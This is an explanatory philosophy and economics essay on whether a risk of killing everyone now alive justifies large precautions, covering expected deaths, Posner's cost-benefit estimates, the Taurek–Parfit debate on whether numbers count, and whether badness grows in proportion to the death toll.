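# Why a Risk to Everyone Alive Can Justify Large Precautions: Aggregation, Catastrophe and the Present Generation

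## What is the argument, in outline?

The present-people case is an argument for spending heavily to prevent catastrophes that could kill most or all of humanity, based only on the interests of people now alive. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected death toll is 8 million. Many philosophers and economists think a toll this large is enough to justify far more prevention than governments pay for.

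"Expected deaths" means the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive therefore amounts to 8 million expected deaths. That figure is an average, since either nobody dies or everybody does. If the death toll could vary, the expected number of deaths is the sum of each possible toll multiplied by its probability, as in any expected value calculation. The benefit of a precaution is the number of expected deaths it prevents, so cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 counts as preventing 4 million.

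The same arithmetic works for familiar disasters. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), Posner, an American judge and law professor, supposed that a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean in 2004 comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. Teaching coastal residents the warning signs and setting up sirens and telephone alerts would probably cost less than the losses these measures could be expected to prevent. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would probably cost more than it is worth, because the yearly cost of protection has to be compared with the average yearly losses, not the whole toll of one tsunami. The period matters just as much for larger risks. A 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone alive will be killed, spread over a century, comes to about 80,000 expected deaths a year.

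We can estimate how often tsunamis occur from records of past ones. But no event has yet killed most of humanity, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, so estimates of that risk have to rely on statistical models, trends in technology and near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### The premises

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

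1. Each death in a catastrophe is bad. Hardly anyone disputes this. The disputes begin when someone moves from one death to many.
2. More deaths are worse, roughly in proportion to their number, so that 2 million deaths are about twice as bad as 1 million. Some philosophers deny that numbers matter in this way at all (*Is it worse when more people die?*). Others accept that more deaths are worse but doubt the proportion (*Does the badness grow in proportion to the number of deaths?*).
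3. A chance of death counts in proportion to its probability, so that a 1-in-1,000 risk to each of 1,000 people counts as much as one certain death. Two questions bear on this: *May small risks and small costs to many people be added together?* and *How small or uncertain can the probability be?*
4. Some precautions lower the probability of catastrophe at a cost that is small by comparison. This is mostly a matter of facts and prices: *What would a government pay to protect people now alive?*, *How large a share of national income could be justified?* and *Is this the best way to save lives, and who should pay?*
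5. So large precautions are justified. Someone might grant everything above and still balk, because a dangerous technology may also promise great benefits to people now alive (*Can the same reasoning favour taking the risk?*).

In philosophy, aggregation means adding up harms or benefits to different people to judge which outcome is worse or which act is right. The argument involves aggregation twice, first in adding up deaths within the catastrophe and then in adding up chances of death across the population. Each person faces a modest risk of 1 in 1,000, and the figure of 8 million expected deaths comes only from adding up that risk across 8 billion people.

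Adding up the risks in this way hides whether they are independent or linked. Suppose that 8 billion people each ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying in unconnected accidents. About 8 million of them would almost certainly die, give or take 10,000 or so. In a global catastrophe the risks are linked, and people die all at once or not at all. The number of expected deaths is the same in both cases, so anyone who accepts the premises as they stand has to treat the cases alike, though not everyone thinks they should be treated alike.

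The argument still works if some of its premises are only roughly true. If 8 billion deaths were only a tenth as bad as strict proportion implies, a 1-in-1,000 risk of them would still weigh as much as 800,000 expected deaths. The argument is more sensitive to the premise about precautions. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book on catastrophes, observed that a risk might be catastrophic and yet, if no available measure can reduce it, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero. Another risk might be so easy to remove that the right amount to spend is far below its expected toll. A large number of expected deaths is therefore a reason to look for precautions, but it does not determine how much any particular precaution is worth.

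### What counts as a catastrophe

Writers set different thresholds for a global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley reserve the term for events that kill at least 5 billion people. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 collection on such risks, set a much lower threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, as Baum (2009) noted in a review. The influenza of 1918–19 killed between 20 million and 40 million people, according to Posner's Project Syndicate article *Coping with catastrophic risks*. That is at least twice the lower threshold but less than a hundredth of the higher one.

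Extinction is the death of every human being, which leaves no later generations. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) counts a collapse from which civilization never recovers and some more exotic dystopias as existential catastrophes. An event from which humanity eventually recovers, even after many millennia, is not an existential catastrophe.

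A nuclear war could easily be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. Smoke from burning cities might cool and dry the planet enough to kill most crops, and the famine might kill more than 5 billion people while the survivors slowly rebuilt. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%.

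If the existential version killed all 8 billion people, it would account for 8 million expected deaths, while a 5% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people accounts for 250 million. So on a count of people now alive, nearly all the expected deaths from nuclear war come from wars that humanity would survive. The 5 billion figure is uncertain. Some researchers doubt that the effects on the atmosphere would be so severe, and Shulman expects a smaller famine, though still deaths in the billions. Even a war that killed 1 billion people would account for 50 million expected deaths. Conversely, a permanent dystopia might be an existential catastrophe that kills nobody, and a count of expected deaths would miss it.

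Economists have a compact way of writing down what is special about extinction. Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, gave it in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026):

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here W is the welfare of society, E marks an expected value, c is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing people get from it, and ρ is the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted. S equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In an ordinary disaster, c drops and later recovers. Extinction sets S to 0 permanently, which removes all later wellbeing from the sum. But the formula counts the whole future. Someone who counts only people now alive would stop adding after a century or so, when nearly all of them will have died anyway, and extinction would then look much more like other very deadly disasters. If badness is proportional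 to the number of deaths, killing 8 billion people is 1.6 times as bad as killing 5 billion.

### Whose lives go into the sum

The number of lives saved by preventing human extinction depends on who is counted. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, Karnofsky lists some possible totals: 8 billion, the number of people alive today; 80 billion, the number who will live over the next ten generations; and 625 quadrillion, one estimate of everyone who could ever be born. Bostrom's estimate, which includes digital people, is well over 10^46. Eliminating a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction would save 8 million expected lives if only people alive today count, and 625 trillion if everyone in the 625 quadrillion estimate does.

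The disagreement is about whether it is a loss when someone who would have had a good life never exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "total view" for the position that it is a loss, because the total amount of wellbeing matters, whoever has it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and a person who never exists is not harmed. Beckstead, Singer and Wage count these unlived lives as a loss. They use the example of the Toba supervolcano, which erupted about 70,000 years ago and which many scientists believe nearly wiped out our ancestors. If our ancestors had died out, some 100 billion later lives would never have been lived, and the deaths in the eruption itself would seem trivial by comparison. Someone counting only the people alive at the time would say those deaths were the whole loss.

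Making the present-people case does not commit anyone to the person-affecting view. A longtermist, for whom improving the far future is a leading moral priority, can run the smaller sum as well, and has a practical reason to do so: more people will accept it. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, agrees with the argument from the far future but doubts that it moves many people. One study he cites found that people discount lives saved a hundred years from now at 8% a year, which makes one life today worth about 2,200 lives then. What the smaller sum does require is that the catastrophes could happen soon. Baum went through the main candidates and found only a few that belong exclusively to the far future, such as the gradual warming of the Sun. Whether the smaller sum is enough is the subject of *Does the case need future generations?*

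### Posner, Matheny and after

The calculations began with Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid strikes, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. In 2007, Jason Matheny estimated the cost of saving lives by preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction, counting future people as well as present ones. Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth Objects?* (2021) updated that estimate with newer data. Shulman and Thornley cite Matheny's article as an example of calculating cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then comparing the result with the ordinary thresholds for government spending, a practice they advise against. They use a standard cost-benefit calculation to argue that governments should do much more about catastrophes even if future generations do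 not matter at all.

Posner's basic tool was the value of a statistical life, the sum a population will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million. According to Parson, Posner put the cost of an asteroid strike that causes extinction at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that number to allow for future lives, and valuing each life at $50,000. Half of the total therefore came from people who did not yet exist. This fits Baum's reading, in which Posner argued that some precautions are worthwhile even for someone who values only the present generation and the next.

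Posner left future lives out for disasters short of extinction. In a talk covered in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he multiplied 100 million American deaths from a bioterrorist attack by $7 million each and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, to reach $1 quadrillion. He put the loss from an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction. Extinction came out lower because he valued each life at only $50,000. He cut the value of a life about a hundredfold wherever the probability of death was below one in a million, which applied to extinction by asteroid but not to the smaller strike. Parson found none of the reasons for this cut persuasive. Without the cut and the doubling, 6 billion deaths at the $2 million Posner used for the smaller strike would come to $12 quadrillion. That is twenty times the loss he used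 for extinction, and it counts only people alive now.

Posner then worked backwards from what governments spent on a risk. He divided that spending by the loss the risk threatened, to find the probability at which the spending would be about right. The $4 million a year then spent on asteroids would be right if the yearly chance of a strike that kills 1.5 billion people were roughly 1 in 800 million, but the estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000. The conclusion that governments were spending too little on asteroids seemed sound to Parson. On bioterrorism, Reason's reporter complained that Posner had counted only direct spending on biodefence and left out intelligence work, military action and medical research that also lower the risk.

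In the case of the particle accelerator, the probability of disaster was in doubt. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, multiplied Posner's illustrative 1-in-10-million chance that collisions would destroy the Earth by 6 billion people and got 600 expected deaths. He then asked physicists at Harvard, who told him that the risk was effectively zero. If they were right, the number of expected deaths was also effectively zero, however many people live on Earth.

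*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) was an early attempt to make the case without counting future people. With 7.6 billion people alive, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, Lewis estimated that immediate extinction would mean a loss of 32.5 years of life per person on average, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed that a programme costing $1 billion a year would cut the risk of extinction over the century from 1% to 0.99%, which gave a cost of about $9,200 for each year of life saved. Lewis called this a first-pass guess, and most of the uncertainty lies in the programme's assumed effect. He added that, on the strictest person-affecting view, the same programme is worth less if it starts ten years later, because some of the people it was meant to protect will have died and those born since do not count.

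## Is it worse when more people die?

Adding up the deaths in a catastrophe makes sense only if more deaths are worse than fewer. Most people find this obvious, but the philosopher John Taurek denied it. If he was right, five billion deaths would be no worse than the death of one other person, and we could not use a figure such as 8 million expected deaths to decide which dangers to deal with first.

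### Taurek's case

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discussed an example from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Someone owns a small supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, whom Taurek called David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think the owner ought to save the five, unless there is some special reason not to, such as a promise to David. Their reason is that five deaths are worse than one.

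Suppose first that the drug belongs to David. Taurek thought that David may take it himself, and that if the five took it by force they would be murderers. Anyone trying to persuade David to give it up would have to tell him that five deaths are worse than his own. David could answer, "Worse for whom?" Each outcome is worse for the people who die in it. Taurek could not see what it would mean for one outcome to be simply worse, in a way that David too would have to accept.

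Now suppose the drug belongs to a friend of David's. Taurek argued that if David may save himself, the friend may save him too. But merely liking David could not release the friend from a serious duty, such as a contractual duty to deliver the drug to the five. Taurek concluded that the friend never had a duty to save the five, and that an owner who has never met any of the six does not have one either.

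Taurek's reason was that a death matters because of the loss to the person who dies, and that loss is no greater because four other people die as well. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save the five in one room rather than the one in another, because five are worth five times as much, but he refused to think about people in this way. Each of the five people stands to lose one life, as David does, and nobody stands to lose five. He thought the same about pain, because many people each having a mild headache does not give any of them a migraine.

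So Taurek would flip a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance of surviving. He said he would do the same if he could save either one person or fifty. Sanders, a critic, applied the coin toss to a choice between one person and ten billion. As Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One*, Taurek said only that he would flip the coin, and his view allows the owner to save either group outright. Many readers took him to mean that everyone must flip it.

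C. S. Lewis had made a similar claim in *The Problem of Pain*. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, we can say that the room contains 2x of pain, but nobody in it feels 2x. Lewis concluded that there is no such thing as a sum of suffering. In his view, once one person suffers as much as a person can, the universe contains all the suffering it ever could, and a million fellow sufferers add no more pain.

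Elizabeth Anscombe had answered Foot in 1967 with a short note, "Who is Wronged?", which Taurek read only after writing his own paper. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Saving the Many or the Few* (2022) sets out an argument of this kind in three steps: saving the one wrongs nobody; if saving the one is wrong, it must wrong somebody; so saving the one is not wrong. The case for the first step is that none of the five had a better claim to the drug than David, so none of them has a complaint when David gets it. The second step is easier to doubt, since anyone who thinks an act can be wrong because of its results, whoever they affect, will reject it. Anscombe's own position was milder than Taurek's. According to Muñoz, she allowed that the larger number can be an intelligible reason for saving the five, but held that someone who saves David instead does nothing wrong.

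### Parfit's replies

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) first objected to the inference from what David may do to what everyone else may do. Most of us believe that people may give some priority to their own lives. But this permission is agent-relative, meaning that it allows each of us to favour ourselves but does not allow others to favour us. So the fact that David may save himself does not show that a stranger may save him and let five others die.

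To show what happens without this distinction, Parfit imagined that we could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, and would lose nothing either way. The second stranger may perhaps save his own arm and let the first die. If so, Taurek's reasoning allows us to save the arm for him, and Taurek accepted this. Parfit then applied the same reasoning to pain. If I may spare myself a minor pain rather than relieve a stranger's agony, Taurek would have to say that we have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain, even when both are equally easy to relieve. Parfit could think of nobody else who believed this.

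Parfit treated friendship in a similar way. Losing someone we love would be terrible, and this may be why we are permitted to save that person rather than five strangers. An owner who loves none of the six would suffer no such loss. If David is only an acquaintance whom the owner would prefer to save, Parfit thought few people would give up the duty to save the five because of that preference.

Taurek also argued that if five deaths were worse, David would be morally deficient for preferring to survive. Parfit replied that we can prefer the worse of two outcomes without moral failing when the better one would demand too great a sacrifice of us. He also saw a problem with the question "Worse for whom?" Suppose that no outcome is ever simply worse than another, and that, promises and the like aside, we have a moral reason to prevent something only if it would be worse. Then we have no such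 reason to prevent even an outcome that is worse for everybody, which Parfit did not think Taurek could accept.

These replies weaken Taurek's argument, but they do not show that five deaths are worse than one. To show that, Parfit argued that suffering can be added up across people. A person might reasonably think that fifty minor headaches, spread over the years, would be worse than a single migraine. That person would suffer more in total, although no one headache is as bad as the migraine. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering as before, and "sum of suffering" means the same thing as it did within one life. Parfit asked why Lewis, if he insisted that one person must feel the whole sum, would not also insist that the person must feel it all at once. A pain that lasts for months would then be no worse than its worst moment. Parfit suspected that Lewis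 had confused the false claim that the suffering of more people is not more suffering with the moral claim that it does not matter more.

The comparison works less neatly for deaths, since nobody can die fifty times. The nearest equivalent is years of life. Someone who loses forty years loses more than someone who loses ten, and if years add up across lives as they do within one, four people who lose ten years each lose forty between them. Taurek could still object that a person with fifty headaches lives through all of them, whereas nobody lives through all the headaches when fifty people have one each. He continued to deny that pains add up across people in a reply to Parfit published in 2021, after Taurek's death. Parfit seems to have shown that such sums make sense. It is harder to show that they matter morally by comparing them with sums within one life, because the difference between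 the two is what Taurek cared about.

Parfit's last reply concerned equality. Taurek had ended his paper by comparing a policy of saving the larger group to a policy of saving people with high IQs or prestigious positions first. He thought neither policy shows equal concern for each person's survival. Parfit argued instead that we save the larger group because we give equal weight to saving each person in it: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He granted that there is something to be said for giving David a chance, since it is David's bad luck to be outnumbered and in a way that is unfair. But a coin toss would only pass the bad luck to someone else.

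### Breaking the tie

The American philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to reach Parfit's conclusion without adding anything up. *Saving the Greatest Number* (Brooks 2002) describes the problem with three boats. You are alone in one, and the other two are sinking. One holds A, the other holds B and C, and you have time to reach only one.

If C were not there, A and B would have equal claims to rescue, and the choice would be a tie. If you still treat it as a tie when C is in the boat, C can object, on C's own behalf, that you are giving C's life no weight. So B's claim balances A's, and C's claim breaks the tie. *Who Is Afraid of Numbers* quotes a passage in which Kamm stresses that if you go to A, only C has a complaint, because no other claim balances C's. The justification for saving B and C appeals to C rather than to the group, so it suits Scanlon's contractualism, the theory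 that an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to each affected person, taken one at a time.

In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka rejects this argument, as he had in an earlier article. He objects that C's claim alone, like B's, would only tie with A's. It breaks the tie only because B's claim is already on the same side. So the rescuer has compared A's claim with B's and C's together, which is the adding up that Kamm and Scanlon had hoped to avoid.

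Otsuka, who was not defending Taurek, argued that sceptics who refuse to combine claims end up with circular preferences if they also compare people two at a time and favour whoever stands to gain more. In his example, a disease has paralysed all the limbs of four people, and there are three pills. One pill would give any of the first three people the use of both arms. The fourth person would regain one limb with each pill, up to three. The sceptic starts with one pill for each of the first three people and opposes moving any pill to the fourth, because each move takes two limbs from somebody to give the fourth person one more. Yet the sceptic also prefers giving the fourth person all three pills to sharing them among the first three, because the fourth would regain three limbs and nobody else would regain more than two. According to Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek*, the philosopher Kirsten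 Meyer replied that the four are equally badly off and have equally strong claims, even though one could gain more. Taurek avoids the circle more simply, because he denied that we must save even one person's life rather than another's arm. What to do when the harms differ in size is a large, separate question (*May small risks and small costs to many people be added together?*).

Other philosophers have proposed a compromise, a weighted lottery that gives the larger group the larger chance. In Jens Timmermann's version, the rescuer draws one name, with an equal chance for everyone, and saves that person along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. In the drug case, the five would have a 5 in 6 chance of surviving, and David would have a 1 in 6 chance. The average number of deaths would be 3 with Taurek's coin, about 1.7 with the lottery, and 1 if the owner always saved the five.

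The difference between the lottery and saving the larger group almost disappears when the numbers are very unequal. In a choice between one person and ten billion, the one would have about a 1-in-10-billion chance of being saved. So for threats to most of humanity, whether numbers count at all matters far more than whether they count fully or only as weights in a lottery. Sanders thought that they do count when the difference is huge, even if a coin toss might be acceptable when choosing between one person and five.

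Muñoz doubts that equality can settle the dispute. He compares the two sides to voting rules, with each person in danger voting for their own survival. Under majority rule, which resembles Parfit's view, the option with more votes wins. Under unanimity rule, which resembles Taurek's, no option beats another unless everybody prefers it. Both rules treat the voters as equals, in that the result would stay the same if two voters exchanged preferences. The tie-breaking argument also requires that one extra vote always break a tie. Neither unanimity rule nor a two-thirds rule meets this requirement, but neither seems to treat anyone as less than an equal.

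Muñoz makes a similar point about another argument of Kamm's. Kamm argues that saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Cait and no worse for anyone. Saving only Bob is just as good as saving only Al, so saving Bob and Cait must be better than saving only Al. Muñoz replies that Taurek can deny the second step, that saving Bob is just as good as saving Al. Perhaps Bob's survival and Al's are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are good in different ways, and we cannot swap one for the other in a comparison as we could two equal sums of money.

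Muñoz finds Taurek's view extreme and close to incredible, but he conjectures that nobody can refute or prove it from premises that both sides accept. If he is right, the belief that more deaths are worse is much like other basic moral beliefs. Nearly everybody holds it, and they have good grounds for relying on it, but they may have no deeper reason to give someone who doesn't share it.

### When everyone is in danger

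In all these cases the rescuer has to leave somebody behind, but a programme that deflects asteroids protects everyone. If it halves a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone will die, it lowers each person's own chance of dying in this way by 1 in 2,000 and puts nobody in more danger.

Numbers sceptics have no reason to object to that. The sceptic Otsuka describes agrees that we should save A and B rather than A alone if we can, because this is better for B and worse for nobody. The sceptic can likewise say that it would be worse for everyone to die than for any one of us to die alone, because it would be worse for all the others and no better for that one person.

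Taurek came close to accepting precautions of this kind. He imagined a volcanic island with many people at the north end, a few at the south, and one Coast Guard ship. He did not deny that the captain might have a duty to sail north, but he thought the duty would come from an agreement among the islanders, who all own the ship. If none of them knew where an eruption would catch them, they could all agree to a policy of saving as many as possible, because it would give each of them the best chance of survival. Some islanders may still die under this policy so that others can live. A precaution against extinction should be easier to agree on, since it protects everyone at once. Munoz-Dardé, in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, also treats social policy separately from the choices of a single rescuer, though she does not think that bare numbers are what matters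 there either.

*Save the Five*, a more recent reply to Taurek, takes the thought about chances further. Suppose a die roll yesterday decided which one of six people went to a small island, while the other five went to a bigger one. The rescuer does not know the result and can send a ship to only one island. If we could raise the chance that one of the six, Alex, survives from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6 without affecting anybody else, we surely should. But doing this for each of the six amounts to sending the ship to the bigger island rather than the small one. So *Save the Five* concludes that a sceptic who accepts such improvements must save the five, at least while nobody knows who is where.

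The sceptic might say that everything changes once we know who the people are. But it would be strange if learning a name or a social security number could cancel a duty to save five people rather than one. Perhaps knowing all six people deeply could, but few rescuers do, and a government preparing for a pandemic certainly doesn't know the people who might die that well.

Precautions also cost money. The sceptic can ask whether each person's gain in safety is worth that person's share of the cost, but cannot weigh the total cost against 8 million expected deaths. The size of the population then matters indirectly, because it affects each person's share. An $8 billion programme would cost $1 each if 8 billion people paid for it equally, and $1 million each if there were only 8,000 people, though each person's gain in safety could be the same. So a sceptic can favour a large precaution partly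 because it protects a large population, without believing that a larger death toll is worse.

This works less well if the costs fall on a few people. Someone who loses a livelihood when a government bans a dangerous technology may have a stronger complaint against the ban than any one person would have against forgoing a small gain in safety. A shelter with places for only some of the population brings back Taurek's original problem, because its builders have to decide whom to leave outside.

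The sceptic also cannot always put the danger to everyone first. Suppose a government can remove only one of two dangers, a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone will die or a 1-in-1,000 chance that only the 10,000 people on a certain island will. The islanders gain equally either way, and everyone else gains only if the government removes the danger to everyone, so the sceptic can agree to remove that one. Now suppose the danger to the island alone is 1 in 100. Counting expected deaths still makes the choice easy, because removing the danger to everyone would prevent about 8 million expected deaths and removing the island's would prevent 100. But the sceptic faces a conflict, because each islander would be safer by a further 9 in 1,000 if the government removed the island's danger, while everyone else would be safer by 1 in 1,000 if it removed the other.

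A sceptic who compares people two at a time has to side with the islanders. Taurek's view would allow either choice. An agreement in advance would not help, because the islanders already know where they live. Taurek made the same point about a minority who know that they live at the southern end. Parfit replied that the majority should pay the minority's share of the rescue service. That might make dealing with the danger to everyone fairer, but it would not make the islanders safer. A health ministry faces a similar conflict when it can pay either for pandemic preparations or for a drug that some patients need to survive the year. If numbers do not count, the ministry cannot justify turning those patients away by citing the number of people a pandemic might kill.

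## Does the badness grow in proportion to the number of deaths?

Someone can agree that more deaths are worse and still doubt that a thousand times as many deaths are a thousand times as bad. If we use the figure of 8 million expected deaths to measure how bad the risk is, we treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of 8 billion deaths as being as bad as 8 million certain deaths. The two are equally bad only if badness grows in strict proportion to the number killed.

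Badness might instead flatten, so that each further death adds less than the one before, or steepen, so that each adds more. A simple formula covers all three shapes:

badness = N^a

If the badness of N deaths is N^a, it grows in proportion to the number of deaths when a is 1, more slowly when a is below 1, and faster when a is above 1. A 1-in-1,000 risk of killing all 8 billion people alive then has an expected badness of (8 billion)^a ÷ 1,000, while 8 million certain deaths have a badness of (8 million)^a. The ratio of the first to the second is 1,000^(a − 1), so the risk is about half as bad as the certain deaths when a is 0.9 and about twice as bad when a is 1.1.

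That comparison understates the effect of the exponent, because flattening or steepening the curve also changes the badness of a single disaster that kills 8 million. Governments more often have to compare a catastrophe with deaths that happen one at a time, on the roads or in hospitals, and the exponent matters more in that comparison.

| Exponent a | The risk compared with one event certain to kill 8 million | Number of separate single deaths that would be as bad |
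|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about half as bad | about 820,000 |
| 1 | equally bad | 8 million |
| 1.1 | about twice as bad | about 78 million |

A small change in the exponent can therefore change the answer tenfold.

### The case for proportionality

The usual argument for proportionality is that every life is worth the same, or, as *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) puts it, "a life is a life". Saving 200 people is then worth twice as much as saving 100, however many others remain in danger. Rescuing the last hundred people matters as much as rescuing the first hundred, because each group has as much to lose. If each additional death added less badness than the one before, the value of saving a group would depend on how many other people die, even though the group's members would lose the same thing in every case.

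Another argument starts from each person's own chance of dying. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, economists multiply the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, whether or not the deaths would come together. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that any method based only on people's individual prospects ignores this difference, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying is the same for me whether or not everyone else would die with me.

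Giving up proportionality can mean choosing something worse for everybody. Suppose all 8 billion of us must face either a single event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, or an unconnected risk of 1 in 1,500 for each person, which would kill about 5.3 million people. Everyone is safer with the unconnected risks. But someone who sets a at 0.9 must prefer the single event, because its expected badness is about 820,000, against 1.1 million for the separate deaths taken as one total. Someone who sets a at 1.1 makes the opposite mistake and would prefer unconnected risks of 1 in 600 to a shared risk of 1 in 1,000.

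If badness isn't proportional to the number of deaths, we also have to decide which deaths to count as one event. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares a train accident at Kaprun that killed 155 people, after which Austria held two days of national mourning, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010, which few people would call a catastrophe. With an exponent of 1.1, the road deaths have a badness of 552 if each is a separate event and about 1,040 if the year's toll is one event. If badness is proportional, the total is 552 either way. Stefánsson suggests that we might count 155 extra road deaths as one outcome if they all resulted from a decision to raise the speed limit, and as many outcomes if no single policy caused them.

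### Why a large disaster might be worse than its share

The main argument that each additional death is worse than the last is that people depend on one another. Stefánsson imagines Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. If one of them dies, the village loses a person and half its medical care. The second death does more damage because it leaves the village with no doctor. For a similar reason, the American president and vice president do not travel together. Flying separately does not reduce the expected number of deaths, but if each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, it cuts the chance of losing both from one in a million to one in a trillion.

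The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, applied this idea to whole countries. He compared a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die with the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases, but Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because he thought losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

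This seems right, since a country that loses most of its people may also lose its hospitals, courts, power supply and ability to rebuild. But we have to be careful not to count the same harm twice. If 5 billion people die in a nuclear war mostly because farming and trade collapse, those deaths are already in the total. The badness grows faster than the number of deaths because of the further harm to people who survive.

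The loss of institutions harms only survivors, so it adds no harm if everyone dies. Suppose a catastrophe kills 5 billion people and harms each of the 3 billion survivors a quarter as much as death would have. The total is as bad as 5.75 billion deaths, or 15% more than proportionality implies. If all 8 billion die, the total is just 8 billion deaths. So for someone who counts only people now alive, the loss of institutions makes very large disasters worse than their death tolls alone imply, but doesn't make extinction worse. Extinction also leaves the dead without descendants, but this is a loss to people now alive only in a limited sense (*Does the case need future generations?*).

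Many people also find a disaster more horrible than the same number of scattered deaths. Some European regulators build this into their rules by drawing a line on a chart to limit how often accidents of each size may happen. If the line has a slope of 1, accidents that kill at least 100 people must be ten times rarer than those that kill at least ten. With a slope of 2, they must be a hundred times rarer. Another rule adds to the expected number of deaths some multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the toll could vary. For a 1-in-1,000 chance of 8 billion deaths, the standard deviation is about 253 million, so adding just one standard deviation raises the figure from 8 million to about 261 million. Rheinberger and Treich object that such rules have little theory behind them, and it is hard to see why the standard deviation is the right thing to add.

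Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, doubted that any function of the number of deaths alone could measure an accident's impact on society. They thought an accident matters to society partly because it signals future trouble. A reactor accident that kills nobody may frighten people more than a bus crash that kills thirty, because it suggests that other reactors are unsafe. Such a signal is a good reason to investigate the reactor, but it has little to do with how bad the deaths are.

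### Keeney's conflict

Aversion to catastrophe can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). He assumed that we rank risks by some function of the number of deaths and that, other things equal, we prefer to spread danger evenly rather than concentrate it on a few people. We must then prefer a gamble over the number of deaths to a certain outcome with the same expected number, which means that *a* in the formula must be below 1. Aversion to catastrophe requires *a* to be above 1, so someone who ranks risks this way cannot be averse to catastrophe and also prefer the even spread.

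Stefánsson compares two cases. In the first, Ann will certainly die and Bob will live. In the second, each of them faces an independent 50% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both. Sharing the risk seems fairer, but it brings a 25% chance that both will die, along with a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of none. If the badness of n deaths is n^a, Ann's certain death has a badness of 1, and the shared risk has an expected badness of 0.5 + 0.25 × 2^a. The shared risk is better if a is 0.9, when its expected badness is 0.97, and worse if a is 1.1, when it is 1.04.

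Rheinberger and Treich note that the result depends on the two risks being independent. If a coin toss decided which of the two would die, Ann and Bob would have equal chances and exactly one of them would die, so we could be fair without risking both lives. But N^a gives the coin toss the same score as Ann's certain death, because one person dies in each case. Someone who prefers the coin toss must therefore care about something besides the number of deaths. Keeney himself allowed for this in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), written with Robert Winkler, which models the fairness of the process, the fairness of the outcome and the loss of life separately.

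Once we account for fairness separately, Keeney's theorem no longer gives us a reason to think that each additional death is less bad than the one before. Many people would probably rather let everyone run a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction than condemn 8 million people in one known region to certain death. We could explain this preference by saying that 8 billion deaths are less than a thousand times as bad as 8 million, or equally well by saying that it is unfair to single out one region.

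### Can flattening be defended?

A better defence of the view that badness grows more slowly than the number of deaths appeals to equality. If half the population dies, the dead are much worse off than the survivors, but if everyone dies, nobody is worse off than anybody else. So a person who dislikes unequal outcomes has a reason to think that 8 billion deaths are less than twice as bad as 4 billion.

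Under a measure proposed by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, each additional death can add less badness than the one before. The measure scores an outcome by the level of wellbeing that would be equally good overall if everyone had it. If being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, the death of half the population leaves an average of 0.5. Someone averse to inequality would judge that outcome to be only as good as everyone having a lower level, say 0.25. With that degree of aversion, the badness of losing a share x of the population is 1 − (1 − x)². Losing half of humanity has a badness of 0.75 and losing all of it has a badness of 1, so in a population of 8 billion, the first 4 billion deaths are three times as bad as the last 4 billion.

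I have found no simpler principled argument that each additional death adds less badness than the one before, and this argument weakens the present-generation case for large precautions less than it might seem to.

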